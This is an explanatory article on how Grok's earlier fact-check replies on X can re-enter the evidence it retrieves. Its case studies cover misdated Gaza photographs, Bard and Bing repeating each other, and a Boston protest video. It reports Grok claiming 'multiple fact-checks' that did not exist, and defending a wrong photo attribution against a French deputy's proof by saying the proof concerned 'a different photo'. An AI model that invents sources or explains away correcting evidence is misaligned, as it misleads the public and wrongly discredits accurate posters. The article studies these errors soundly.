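# When Grok's earlier fact-checks become evidence for its later ones

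## How Grok gathers evidence and how its own replies enter it

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. Since March 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) have been able to question it publicly by writing "@grok" in a post. Many ask it to fact-check someone else's post, usually with the words "is this true?" Grok's answer appears in the thread as an ordinary post. Because Grok can also search X for evidence, it can find its own earlier answers when it checks a later claim. In July and August 2025, Grok kept misdating photographs from Gaza after people had corrected it. One possible reason is that it was drawing on copies of its own earlier replies.

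Suppose a user posts a photograph of a flooded street and correctly says it was taken this morning. A few hours later, someone else replies "@grok is this true?" The delay is typical. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that the median verification request came six hours after the post.

X hands the request to a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the bot, comes before the request. The model also gets the conversation in which the request appears, as is clear from a July 2025 statement by the @grok account that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog. According to the statement, an instruction to follow the user's tone and context had led the bot to prioritize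 earlier posts in the thread, including "unsavory" ones.

The next step, if it happens, is retrieval, in which software fetches outside documents and adds them to the text the model works from. According to X's help page about Grok, the model determines whether to search public X posts and the live web. Suppose it then writes a reply that wrongly dates the flood to 2021. X publishes the reply under the question, after a median wait of 2.68 minutes in Bobek and colleagues' data. The reply is then a post like any other, with an author, a time and searchable text. It is now part of Grok's *evidence pool*, which is everything the chatbot can retrieve or receives when it answers, including posts, threads, images, notes and web pages.

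### What the search tool fetches

xAI's *X Search*, a documentation page for programmers who build their own products on Grok, gives the fullest account of how Grok searches. It lists four functions.

- **Keyword search** looks for words, accepts X's advanced operators (a restriction to one account, for example) and sorts its results by "Top" or "Latest".
- **Semantic search** looks for posts close in meaning, so it can bring back a post that shares hardly a word with the query.
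- **User search** finds accounts by name or description. It returns profiles and no posts, which makes it the least likely of the four to carry an old answer back, though it could lead the model to an account worth searching.
- **Thread fetch** loads one post together with its parent posts and its replies.

The model picks the functions, writes the queries and can run several rounds. In xAI's sample usage record, two X searches return 44 posts. Programmers can let the model view images and videos in the posts it finds, through separate settings that are both off by default. There is also a web search tool. In xAI's sample code for it, the search is limited to grokipedia.com, an encyclopaedia whose articles Grok itself generates.

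This documentation covers the developer tool. The public @grok account may use the same functions or different ones, with its own settings. X and the account have disclosed that the public bot has access to posts, the web and the surrounding thread, which broadly matches the documentation. Outsiders can only guess at finer details, such as whether it opens images in the posts its searches find, or how many searches it would run for the flooded street. The documentation therefore shows which function could return an old answer, but not whether the public bot used that function on a given day.

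### Six ways back into the pool

People often screenshot Grok's answers, reword them and argue from them. A *copy* is any post, screenshot, paraphrase, note or article whose claim derives from an earlier answer and that adds no new observation. If a resident replies that the picture shows her street and that the blue shop in it opened in 2023, her post is not a copy, even if she also quotes Grok, because she has added an observation. Her post would be a copy if it said only that the picture is from 2021 because Grok had dated it to that year.

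| What comes back | What could fetch it | What the route depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The @grok post itself | Keyword search, including a search of Grok's own account; semantic search | The reply matches the new query in wording or meaning |
| The thread around it | Thread fetch; on the public bot, also the conversation that comes with the request | The new question sits in the same thread, or a search result leads there |
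| A "Grok said" screenshot | Keyword or semantic search, by way of the caption | Image reading, if the claim stands only inside the picture |
| A user's paraphrase | Semantic search; keyword search if the telling words survive | Nothing beyond a match; the post need not mention Grok |
| A Community Note | Possibly thread fetch, if the tool returns notes along with posts; otherwise a post or web page that quotes the note | The note's display under the post, or somebody's quotation of it |
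| A web page | Web search | Some site has repeated the answer |

Grok's earlier replies probably enter its evidence most often through the thread. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) sampled 41,735 exchanges between August and November 2025, and in 49.6% of them the user had called Grok deep inside a conversation. They note that such conversations may already contain other exchanges with Grok. Users also keep asking about the same posts. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) drew a 10% sample of common fact-check queries from January and February 2026, which after exclusions left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. The true number of queries per post must be higher, because the sample omitted nine tenths of the queries. The second person to doubt the flood photograph may well be asking in a thread that already contains Grok's first answer.

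Whether the model retrieves that first answer depends on how the thread branches and which post it fetches. The answer is a reply to the first doubter's question, so it is on a different branch from the second question. If the model fetches the second question and its parent posts, it gets the photograph but not the first answer. If it fetches the photograph's post with its replies, it may also get the first answer. xAI's page does not specify how many levels of replies a fetch returns, though its usage count includes "every post of a fetched thread".

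The image setting matters for screenshots only when Grok has to find them by searching. If a user tags @grok directly beneath a screenshot, the picture is part of the post under discussion, and Grok presumably reads it as it does the flood photograph.

Paraphrases of Grok's replies are the hardest copies to recognise. Mei and colleagues saw users quote earlier Grok posts to back up a point instead of calling Grok again, and readers can at least see where a quotation came from. If someone writes "that flood pic is from 2021" without mentioning Grok, the post looks exactly like that person's own knowledge. Grok has taken casual remarks on X at face value before. The *Columbia Journalism Review* recalled in February 2025 that one of Grok's news summaries had said the basketball player Klay Thompson was accused of vandalising houses with bricks, apparently because of a joke.

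A copy of a Grok reply, such as a screenshot posted from another account, can also remain online after the reply and the user's question are gone. Mei and colleagues could recover only 85% of the Grok replies in their sample after 48 hours. In most of the deletions they checked by hand, the user's question was gone too.

Fewer kinds of Grok's replies can enter its evidence through Community Notes. A Community Note is a short correction that X users write and rate. X shows it under a post once raters whose past ratings differ agree that it is helpful. Until then it is a proposed note, which ordinary readers do not see. As Wack and Warren explain, X displays only notes that flag a post as potentially misleading. A note that repeats Grok's wrong date for the flood could appear under the photograph because it contradicts the caption. If Grok had wrongly confirmed a false caption, a note agreeing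 with Grok could never appear under the post.

Note writers often have a chance to read Grok's replies first. Bobek and colleagues found that somebody had asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note before that note became visible. But there is little sign that note writers respond to Grok, since the number of Grok requests under a post did not predict whether a helpful note followed. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about displayed a note. AI-written notes could give Grok's replies a more direct way into notes. xAI's documentation on retrieval mentions posts and profiles but not notes, so it is unclear whether Grok also receives a post's note when it fetches the post.

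### Small audiences, large archive

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok and to the bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. Wack and Warren cite the study's total as 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025, but the total differs between versions of the paper. One abstract has 1,671,841, while the news site Indicator reported almost 1.4 million, and both give their figure as 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

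These totals probably understate how often Grok rules on a claim. Mei and colleagues had a language model classify whole exchanges in every language, with more than one label allowed, and it marked 21.7% as fact-checking. They also counted an average of about 13,000 Grok replies an hour, or more than 300,000 a day. Grok answered only 62% of the posts that tagged it.

Few people see most of Grok's replies. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that opened the conversations had a median of 39,304. The average reply had 147 views, so a small share of replies gets most of the views. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work more as a private resource for the person who asks than as a public intervention.

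That seems right for human readers, but a search function finds posts differently. An impression count records how often X showed a post on someone's screen, mostly in feeds and open threads. A search compares a query with stored posts, so a post with two views can match as well as one with two million. Popularity matters only if the ranking uses it, as the "Top" order presumably does. "Latest" sorts by time.

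The two large studies of Grok's replies are evidence that search can find replies nobody has read yet. Bobek and colleagues gathered theirs through X's search interface for programmers, one minute of posts at a time. Mei and colleagues used a similar interface and collected replies so early that their view counts were usually close to zero. Neither team used xAI's own search functions, which may cover or rank posts differently.

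Grok's searches won't necessarily return its earlier replies, even when they are searchable. A handful of searches returns a few dozen posts out of an enormous archive, so one forgotten reply about a famous controversy is unlikely to be among them. Grok's replies are more likely to turn up when few posts discuss the subject. If only five posts on X discuss an obscure photograph and two of them come from Grok, a search for it will probably return both.

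### The self-citation loop

A *self-citation loop* is a chain in which a chatbot retrieves its own earlier answer, or a copy of it, and uses it to support a later answer. Four things have to happen:

1. The chatbot publishes an answer.
2. That answer, or a copy of it, is in the evidence pool when a later question arrives.
3. A search, or the thread itself, puts it in front of the model.
4. The model uses it as support for the new answer.

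Under this definition, a loop can form around a correct answer, and then the only harm is that one piece of evidence looks like more. The same chatbot must be at both ends, so Grok repeating Perplexity's bot doesn't count. Nor does a case where Grok retrieves its old reply and contradicts it. If Grok dates the flood to 2021 twice because the picture resembles a well-known one from that year, that isn't a loop either, even if the pool contains many old replies.

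Outsiders can often establish the first two steps but seldom the last two. According to xAI's *Citations*, each response in the developer tool comes with a list of every source the model encountered, including those it looked at but didn't use. The list can therefore establish the third step but not the fourth. Grok's answers on X give less information about their sources. Wack and Warren had another language model sort 30,390 of Grok's public answers by their sourcing. It found that 30.4% contained a link or named a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or an unspecified search, and the rest offered no evidence. "Self-citation" therefore has to include cases where Grok uses its earlier replies without crediting them.

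Two July 2025 episodes involving Grok 4, which xAI had just released, come close to showing the whole chain. In the first, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *Grok* from another user's screenshot, someone asked the Grok chat app which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its visible reasoning includes a search of X for "Israel Palestine" limited to posts from Grok's own account. The search found nothing recent, perhaps because it required that exact phrase. The model then searched the web for Grok's stance on the conflict and answered "Palestine". Grok deliberately looked for its own past statements, but the record doesn't prove that the pages it found decided the answer.

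The second episode comes from xAI's own account, quoted in Willison (2025). Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, and the phrase became a meme. Because Grok 4 has no surname, it searched the internet when users asked for one, and the searches picked up the meme. Willison calls this the Hitler surname problem. Grok's remark had spread through other people's copies and come back as information about Grok. xAI then added lines to the system prompt, including one that told the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok". Both episodes concern questions about Grok itself, which give the model an obvious reason to search for its earlier words. A question about a flooded street gives it no such reason, so an old reply would more likely turn up by accident, as one match among others.

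Training a model on its own output changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it predicts, so what the model learns can affect any later answer, with or without a search. A self-citation loop changes only the evidence pool. Both can happen with Grok. X's help page describes the search of public posts under one heading and, under another, explains that X may share public posts and users' exchanges with Grok, including the results, with xAI for training.

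How a loop can be broken depends on whether Grok retrieves its earlier reply or was trained on it. A new reply can enter the pool of posts Grok retrieves within minutes, and deleting it removes the original but not its copies. A trained model keeps what it has learned until xAI changes the model. Users also have separate controls for the two. The opt-out in X's settings keeps their posts out of training, but to stop Grok from drawing on those posts in its answers, they have to make their accounts private.

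## The misdated Gaza photographs of July and August 2025

In late July and early August 2025, newspapers around the world printed photographs of hungry children in Gaza. When X users asked Grok about them, it repeatedly said the photographs were years old and came from Iraq or Yemen. The errors involve three cases that people often confuse: a girl at a food queue, a two-year-old boy named Yazan Abu Ful, and a nine-year-old girl named Mariam Dawwas. Yazan's case is the most confusing because at least three news agencies photographed him.

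| Picture | Photographer and date | Where the dispute arose | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl reaching for food | Abdel Kareem Hana, Associated Press (AP), 26 July 2025 | An X post of 27 July | Yazidi girl, Iraq, August 2014 |
| Yazan | Omar al-Qattaa, Agence France-Presse (AFP), 23 July | Front page of *Libération*, 24 July | Yemen, 2016 |
| Yazan in his father's arms | Ahmed Jihad Ibrahim al-Arini, Anadolu, July | A Portuguese analyst's X post | Apparently Yemen, 2016 |
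| Yazan with his mother | Jehad Alshrafi, AP, 23 July | Senator Bernie Sanders's X post, 27 July or later | Yemen, 2016 |
| Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms | Omar al-Qattaa, AFP, 2 August | The French deputy Aymeric Caron's X post, 3 August | Amal Hussain, Yemen, October 2018 |

### The girl at the food queue

Hana photographed the girl at a community kitchen in Gaza City. The next day an X account posted the picture with a correct description, and the post drew more than five million views. Users began asking Grok about it. Dirga's (2025) fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, collected several of the answers. One described the picture as showing a girl from the Yazidi religious minority fleeing the Islamic State group in August 2014, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks". Another named the Reuters photographer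 Rodi Said and gave the date as 11 August. A third, quoted in Deutsche Welle's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025), gave the date as 10 August and placed the girl on a truck. A Facebook post that tagged @grok gave the date as 13 August and the location as a border crossing.

Grok's story stayed the same, but some details changed, including the date, which varied by a day or two. If Grok had been copying one earlier reply, the date would probably not have changed. The variation looks more like a model filling in details around a fixed idea. This is weak evidence, though, because a model can also make mistakes when copying.

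Grok's repeated error may have come from real photographs. Dirga found that Said photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features. A picture by another Reuters photographer, Youssef Boudlal, had a caption about a Yazidi girl fleeing violence in Sinjar, but neither picture matched Hana's.

The "multiple fact-checks" are harder to explain. No sound fact-check could have placed Hana's picture in 2014, so Grok either invented the fact-checks or counted posts that repeated its own claim. It is quite possible that Grok invented them. Adam Berry, a professor of data science at the University of Technology Sydney, told AAP that Grok may reproduce phrases common in fact-checks without checking anything. Dirga also cites a March 2025 study by Columbia University's Tow Center, in which Grok-3 Search cited news sources inaccurately 94% of the time.

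AP's archive establishes the picture's origin. It holds 11 photographs of the food queue, with data recording the time and place, and a second frame shows the same girl from another angle. Greece Fact Check's *This Photo Was Taken in Gaza in 2025, Not Iraq in 2014* (2025) also reports a TinEye search for other copies online, and the earliest it found was from 26 July 2025. A news photograph from 2014 would normally have older copies online.

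Deutsche Welle found that by then many users on X had repeated Grok's version to dismiss the picture as misinformation, and many people had cited it as a reason to think hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. The post had described the picture correctly, but Grok had also told one user that the account behind it was spreading misinformation in a way that fitted "propaganda tactics".

Other users pushed back and left context notes. On 28 July at 2.59am, Grok answered correctly, crediting Hana, giving the date as 26 July 2025 and saying that there was no match from 2014. On 29 July at 9.18am, it answered that "the image is confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq, not Gaza". Dirga gives no time zone, but if both times are in the same one, the answers were a little over thirty hours apart.

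Grok may have learned nothing on 28 July that it could later forget, because a correction in one thread does not change the model that answers in another. The correct answer called the picture a "screenshot", so that user may have supplied a different image from the one in the original post, perhaps with a caption or credit attached. Nobody has published a count of Grok's answers about the photograph, and if a third of them were right throughout, a correct answer followed by a wrong one would be unremarkable.

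### Yazan, photographed by three agencies

The dispute over Yazan began on 24 July, when the French newspaper *Libération* put al-Qattaa's picture of him on its front page. According to *Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social media, press*, a fact-check by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025), users quickly accused the newspaper of printing a stock photograph taken in Yemen in September 2016. AFP's Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) write in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Grok wrongly placed the picture in Yemen in 2016, leading users to accuse *Libération* of manipulation.

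Helena Ferro Gouveia, a Portuguese international affairs analyst, then made the same claim about Anadolu's picture of Yazan in his father's arms. When Lusa asked for her source, she named a post by a journalist at the German newspaper *Bild* and said Grok had confirmed the information. She gave no link and accepted that the journalist might have been mistaken. It is unclear from Lusa's account whether the journalist had relied on Grok. If so, Ferro Gouveia had one source where she thought she had two. She also suggested that people investigate Anadolu's photographer, partly because he has "jihad" in his name.

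A third set of pictures appeared in Sanders's post, in which the senator accused the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, of lying when he said there was no starvation in Gaza. PolitiFact dates Netanyahu's remark to 27 July, so the post must date from that day or later. When a user asked what year the images were from, Grok answered that they showed malnourished children in a hospital in "Houdieda, Yemen", in 2016, and "do not depict current events in Gaza".

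Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced these images to AP's library. According to AP, Alshrafi took them in the Shati refugee camp on 23 July, and the caption names the boy and his mother, Naima Abu Ful. AP published a detailed story about the family on 24 July, so a correct account was online before Sanders posted.

The fact-checks therefore concern different pictures of one child. AAP and Deutsche Welle examined the AP images in Sanders's post. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* summarises a check by the Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS. VRT NWS credits its picture to al-Qattaa, so its check concerns the AFP photograph. Lusa covered the AFP and Anadolu pictures, along with Anadolu's photograph of another boy, Muhammad al-Matouq, which several accounts also placed in Yemen. Lusa doesn't attribute that error to Grok.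 Some people also disputed how far illness explained the children's thinness, but that doesn't affect where or when the pictures were taken.

Combs (2025), in *Incorrect Grok answers amid Gaza devastation show risks of blindly trusting AI*, reports that hundreds of users reposted the answer Grok gave under Sanders's post, initially drowning out those who had verified that the images were recent. The answer spread to Facebook, and Deutsche Welle found Grok making the same claim in French. When users explained the mistake, Grok replied, "I'm committed to facts, not any agenda". It apologised later, after sources and the photographs' data had confirmed that the images came from Gaza.

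Here too, Grok may have repeated an error after admitting it. Lusa found that a Portuguese user had tried several times to correct Grok about Yazan by pointing to other photographs of the family, and that a French user had got it to admit the error. Both exchanges had taken place by 28 July, but Grok's answer to the question under Sanders's post could have come before or after the admission.

The spelling "Houdieda" is a clue to where the Yemen claim came from. The city's name is usually spelled Hodeida or Hodeidah in English. In August 2025, The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reported that the Turkish broadcaster TRT World had illustrated a post about Gaza with a picture from Yemen. Reuters had published that picture in September 2016, with a caption about a malnourished boy at a hospital in "Houdieda, Yemen". Grok's answer has the same year, setting and unusual spelling. *Libération*'s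 accusers also gave the date as September 2016.

So Grok probably took the Yemen story from Reuters's caption, which it could have learned in training or found through a web search, without needing an earlier reply of its own. But by the time Sanders posted, the claim about Yazan had been circulating for at least three days, and Grok was working with a *contaminated pool*, an evidence pool that contained copies of its earlier answer. It could have taken the story from Reuters's caption again or from one of those copies, and its answer could have been word for word the same either way.

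### Mariam Dawwas and the accusation against Caron

Al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August. Her mother, Modallala, told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. Caron, a left-wing, pro-Palestinian member of the French parliament, posted the picture the next day. Grok told users that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, in October 2018. Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025) reports that Grok attributed the photograph to Tyler Hicks of the *New York Times*.

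Users then accused Caron of spreading disinformation, though he had correctly described the day-old photograph. AFP's records of the photographer, date and place confirmed his description, and the picture was also in the Getty image library. Caron called Grok a "dangerous tool for misinformation" and complained that people on X were treating it as a judge of their debates.

Grok first responded to the challenge by stating that it based its answers on "verified sources" and inviting Caron to send specific examples of fake news. When he sent proof of the picture's origin, Grok replied that its "first response" had been correct and that the later references concerned "a different photo".

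That reply is the closest the three cases come to visible self-citation. Grok mentioned its earlier answer, so that answer, or at least somebody's reference to it, was almost certainly in the text it was working from. It then explained away the new evidence to keep the old answer. But Caron was disputing the first answer directly, so Grok could hardly reply without mentioning it. Defending a challenged answer is also different from finding it in a search and treating it as independent support. The exchange is evidence that an earlier reply can influence a later one in the same conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when a stranger asks about the same picture elsewhere.

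Strangers asked Grok about the photograph, and according to Orsini and Mahieddine, it eventually posted a response that acknowledged the error. In reply to further queries the next day, it again said that the photograph came from Yemen. Their report gives no clock times, but Caron posted on 3 August and the report appeared on 6 August, so the error, the admission and the repeated error all fall within about three days.

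### Explanations offered at the time

AFP asked Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, about Grok's return to the wrong answer. He said that telling a chatbot its answer is wrong doesn't mean it will give a different one next time: "Its training data has not changed and neither has its alignment." Alignment here means the later stage of training that shapes which answers a model treats as good or bad. He also thought Grok had strong biases in line with Musk's politics, but warned that outsiders don't know why chatbots give particular replies or how they rank their sources.

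Berry looked at the system prompt that xAI had published for Grok. Under line 38, when a controversial question required a search, Grok was to look for sources representing all sides and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". Berry suspected that this instruction might have played a part in the Hana case, though he said it was difficult to know what Grok was doing. X did not respond to AAP's request for comment.

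Taken literally, the instruction about bias shouldn't have applied, because a photographer's name and a date are not subjective viewpoints. But a model might apply it loosely and discount an agency caption. The instruction to represent all sides could have done more damage, because one side consisted largely of people repeating Grok. A search designed to include them would return copies of Grok's answer alongside AP's account.

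Neither explanation alone can account for the relapses. Training and standing instructions normally stay the same from one question to the next, so they can explain why Grok kept returning to a wrong answer but not why it gave the right one in between. Unless xAI changed the model or its instructions during those hours, the difference came from the user's wording, the image, the thread, the search results or the randomness with which chatbots usually choose their words. Copies of earlier replies could have affected the thread or the search results, but so could AP's caption, a Community Note or a persistent user.

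### Le Chat's answer

AFP also showed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas to Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral AI. Le Chat's training data includes AFP articles, under an agreement between the two companies. The chatbot also said that the picture came from Yemen.

This points towards a *fresh error*, which is a wrong answer the model would give again even if no copy of its earlier answer were in the pool. Le Chat is another company's model and didn't run under Grok's system prompt. As far as anyone has reported, it also hadn't answered the question before. If it still placed the girl in Yemen, something about the picture probably leads models to that answer. The obvious candidate is the large number of published photographs of famine in Yemen. The result is also evidence that neither Berry's prompt line nor Musk's politics was necessary to cause this mistake.

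The other two cases fit the same pattern. Hana's girl resembled Yazidi refugees whom Reuters had photographed in 2014, and Grok's answer about Yazan closely matched a Reuters caption from 2016. The Gaza photographs were only days old, so they were almost certainly missing from the models' training data. A model that tries to recognise a new picture from memory can only match it to older ones. In ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, says that such errors are normal for AI systems that read images, especially with blurred or cropped war pictures with little context.

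Grok was still making such mistakes in 2026. ASL19 describes a video that Grok explained wrongly in one language and then, when asked in Arabic, wrongly linked to Gaza. Because the two mistakes differ, they are easier to explain as separate guesses than as copies of a single answer, although searches in different languages could also find different posts.

In describing AFP's test, Orsini and Mahieddine don't report how they worded the question, how many times they asked it or whether Le Chat searched the web. If it did, it could have found Grok's claim, which people had already shared widely, and its answer would then not be independent of Grok's. They also report only that Le Chat answered "Yemen". If Le Chat had independently named Amal Hussain as well, the case for a shared visual confusion would be much stronger.

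Even a perfect test of Le Chat would not rule out a loop in Grok's later answers. The first wrong answer about a new photograph cannot come from an earlier answer about it, but later errors can have both causes. Grok might misidentify Mariam Dawwas each time it was shown her picture and also find posts that appeared to confirm the mistake. Those posts could make its answer more confident, or lead it to give the wrong answer when it would otherwise have relied on AFP.

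Fresh error is the better-supported explanation for how all three mistakes started, and it could also explain the repetitions. The case for a loop rests on Grok's opportunity to find its earlier wrong answers, since copies were plentiful on X, often in the same threads where people were asking.

### The missing retrieval record

No published log shows which posts Grok retrieved for any of these answers. The fact-checkers worked from screenshots, archived threads and the text of the replies, which don't show this either.

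The most useful log would show, for each of the two dated answers about Hana's photograph, whether Grok searched, which image it received, and whether the results included AP's caption or Grok's own earlier replies. If Grok answered on 29 July without searching and with no earlier reply in the thread, then retrieval played no part and Grok made the mistake anew. If it had retrieved a dozen posts repeating the Yazidi story, a loop would be a serious possibility, but someone would still have to repeat the question without those posts to find out whether they had affected the answer.

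## Tracing a claim back to its first source

Nobody outside xAI can read Grok's retrieval logs, but anyone can take a published answer and trace the sources behind it. Journalists and intelligence analysts do this to catch *circular reporting*, in which a source seems to confirm a story but actually got it from the person who first told it. This happens on Wikipedia when someone adds an invented fact without a footnote, a journalist copies it into an article, and an editor then cites that article as the source. The web comic *xkcd* called this "citogenesis".

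Grok's claims are easier to trace in one respect, because X timestamps every post. If two posts make the same claim and both survive, an investigator can tell which came first.

### The procedure

1. Save the answer with its citations, the question, any image, the thread above it and the time of each post.
2. Open each cited item and check whether it makes the claim at all.
3. Find out what the item rests on. Its author may have seen the thing, may name somebody who did, or may give no basis.
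4. Open whatever the author relied on and ask the same question again. Stop at the *root source*, the first item in the chain, where somebody (or some program) observed, inferred or invented the claim.
5. Draw the chain, with a time on every item and an arrow from each source to whatever repeats it. Use a solid arrow for borrowing that is on record and a dotted one for borrowing that is only likely.
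6. Mark every item that is an earlier answer by the same chatbot, or a copy of one.

Suppose Grok tells someone that a photograph of a flooded street dates from 2021, citing two X posts and a local news site. One post is a screenshot of a reply Grok gave that morning. The other reads "that flood pic is from 2021", and its author, when asked, says she read it in the thread containing Grok's reply. The news site quotes her. All three citations lead back to Grok's morning reply, which cites nothing, so that reply is the root source.

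Saving the answer has to come first because, as Willison points out, the same prompt can produce different results at different times. In the Grok app, users can share a conversation along with its visible reasoning and search results. The conversation Willison shared in July 2025 lists the 10 web pages and 19 posts that its searches returned. Grok's public replies on X usually show much less of this information.

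The website that hosts an item is a poor guide to what the item is. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, a comparison of the sources behind two encyclopaedias, classify a scanned book according to the book itself, not the site that hosts the scan. The same rule suits X, where one link may lead to a photographer's own post and the next to a joke. This matters a great deal for Grok, because its conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, contain 40,624 references to X, compared with 12,507 to Wikipedia, the next most frequent source.

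Citations also cover only part of what Grok retrieves. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), searches on the Grok platform returned 110,684 links, and Grok cited 1,943 of them, or 1.8%. In the study's laboratory runs, the model Grok-4.3 cited 25.5%. So even when all of an answer's citations are sound, Grok may have drawn on an uncited copy of one of its earlier replies. It may also have ignored most of the uncited pages.

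If an answer cites nothing useful, shared mistakes can help trace its source, as the spelling "Houdieda" did with the photograph of Yazan. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found another example in Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia that Grok writes. Its article on an Indian power station contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", a mistake that also appeared in the Wikipedia article, but did not credit Wikipedia. A shared mistake connects two texts but doesn't show which came first, and both may have copied a third, so the investigator also needs dates.

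### Closed, open and untraceable chains

In a *closed loop*, the chain of sources for a claim includes an earlier answer by the same chatbot, and there is a record that the later answer used it as support. The record might be a citation, visible reasoning that relies on the earlier answer, or an admission by the company. The earlier answer can have its own source, such as a news agency's caption, and the claim can be true.

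An *open chain* has a record of every link back to the root source, and no link is an earlier answer by the same chatbot. The claim may still be inaccurate, since the root source may be wrong. A chain is *untraceable* if a link is missing before the root source. An answer with several citations has several branches, and each needs its own verdict.

The best-known early case of chatbots repeating each other can be traced step by step. In March 2023, a writer named Juan Buis asked Google's newly released chatbot, Bard, how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already done so on 21 March. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) reported the error. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then found that article, among others, and told users that Bard had indeed closed. In *Google Bard and Bing Chat* (2023), a Windows Central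 writer describes finding his own article listed as a source for the false claim.

The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traced the claim further back, to a comment Bard had cited from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Somebody there had joked that Google had closed Bard. An investigator who stopped at Bard would have missed this original source. Bing had also cited an article that quoted the claim to say it was false, which is why the second step is to check what a cited item actually claims. Bing changed its answer before The Verge had finished writing, so a reader who checked the next day could not have reproduced it.

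An answer can name its sources and still be untraceable. In March 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Grok told users that a genuine video of fires in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California. When people objected, it replied that it had "checked the sources again including BBC/Al Jazeera/AP". An investigator can search those three outlets for a matching report, but without a specific article to open, they cannot tell what Grok had read, if anything.

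### The Boston "No Kings" video

On 18 October 2025, crowds gathered across the United States for the "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump. MSNBC aired aerial footage of the crowd on Boston Common, and a clip of it spread on X. An AI program then proposed a Community Note on one post with the clip. The note began, "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally". The word "today's" suggests that the program wrote it on the day of the rally.

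CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies the program as "Zesty Walnut Grackle", one of eight AI accounts that together wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. X's raters never approved this note.

The note had three links. BBC Verify describes them as links about 2017 protests in Boston and found that none supported the claim that the footage was old. *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017* (Thompson, 2025), a Lead Stories fact-check, reproduces the draft note. The visible part of the Reuters link there looks more like an article about No Kings, which would fit the note's concession that the 2025 rally was large. The sources could confirm that both events took place, but as far as anyone has documented, only the note connected the video to the 2017 protests.

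Grok repeatedly gave users the same wrong date. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) reports that Grok cited a "community note" and "multiple fact-checks". The fact-checks didn't exist, and the note was only the unapproved draft. Screenshots of the note and of Grok's replies spread widely. On 19 October, Senator Ted Cruz reshared a post by Senator Elizabeth Warren that contained the footage. *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2025) quotes his comment: "Why are Dems dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". Cruz's post later disappeared from his account.

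| Link in the chain | Evidence for it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| From the note's three sources to the note | BBC Verify found no support for the date in any of them | No basis for the date found |
| From the note to Grok's replies | Grok mentioned a "community note"; BBC Verify writes that the claim "appears" to come from the draft | Probable |
| From the note to other users' posts | One widely shared clip had a picture of the draft in its corner | On record |
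| From the screenshots to Cruz | CJR reports that screenshots of the note were the basis for his post | Reported, though the comment quoted from his post gives no source |
| From an earlier Grok reply to the note | None | Unknown |

The bottom row is empty, so this is a chain from one AI system to another but not a proven closed loop. CJR notes that X cannot see how developers build their note-writing programs. This program may have used a Grok reply, copied a user's post or made the mistake independently.

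Grok may also have misidentified the Boston clip without the note. A large crowd had filled the same park in August 2017, so a model matching the clip from memory had an obvious candidate. A month before the Boston rally, Grok had dated a police video of a London march to 2020, as Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) established. Cole's *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* quotes a similar, AI-written explanation, that Grok misidentified the Boston clip because of "superficial similarities to archived footage". This is weak evidence, because an AI's account of a chatbot's error needs a source like any other claim, and Cole quotes none.

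The times of the posts could narrow this down. X publishes data on proposed notes, including their creation times. The note can only have copied Grok's answer if Grok's earliest reply with the 2017 date predates the note. Even then, somebody would have to find out what the program had read to know whether it copied the answer. No published account compares the two times.

It is also unclear how Grok got access to an unapproved draft. Grok does pick up approved notes quickly. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found it citing one within a minute of the note's earliest known appearance. In the Boston case, Grok may have received the draft along with the post, or drawn on somebody's screenshot or description of it.

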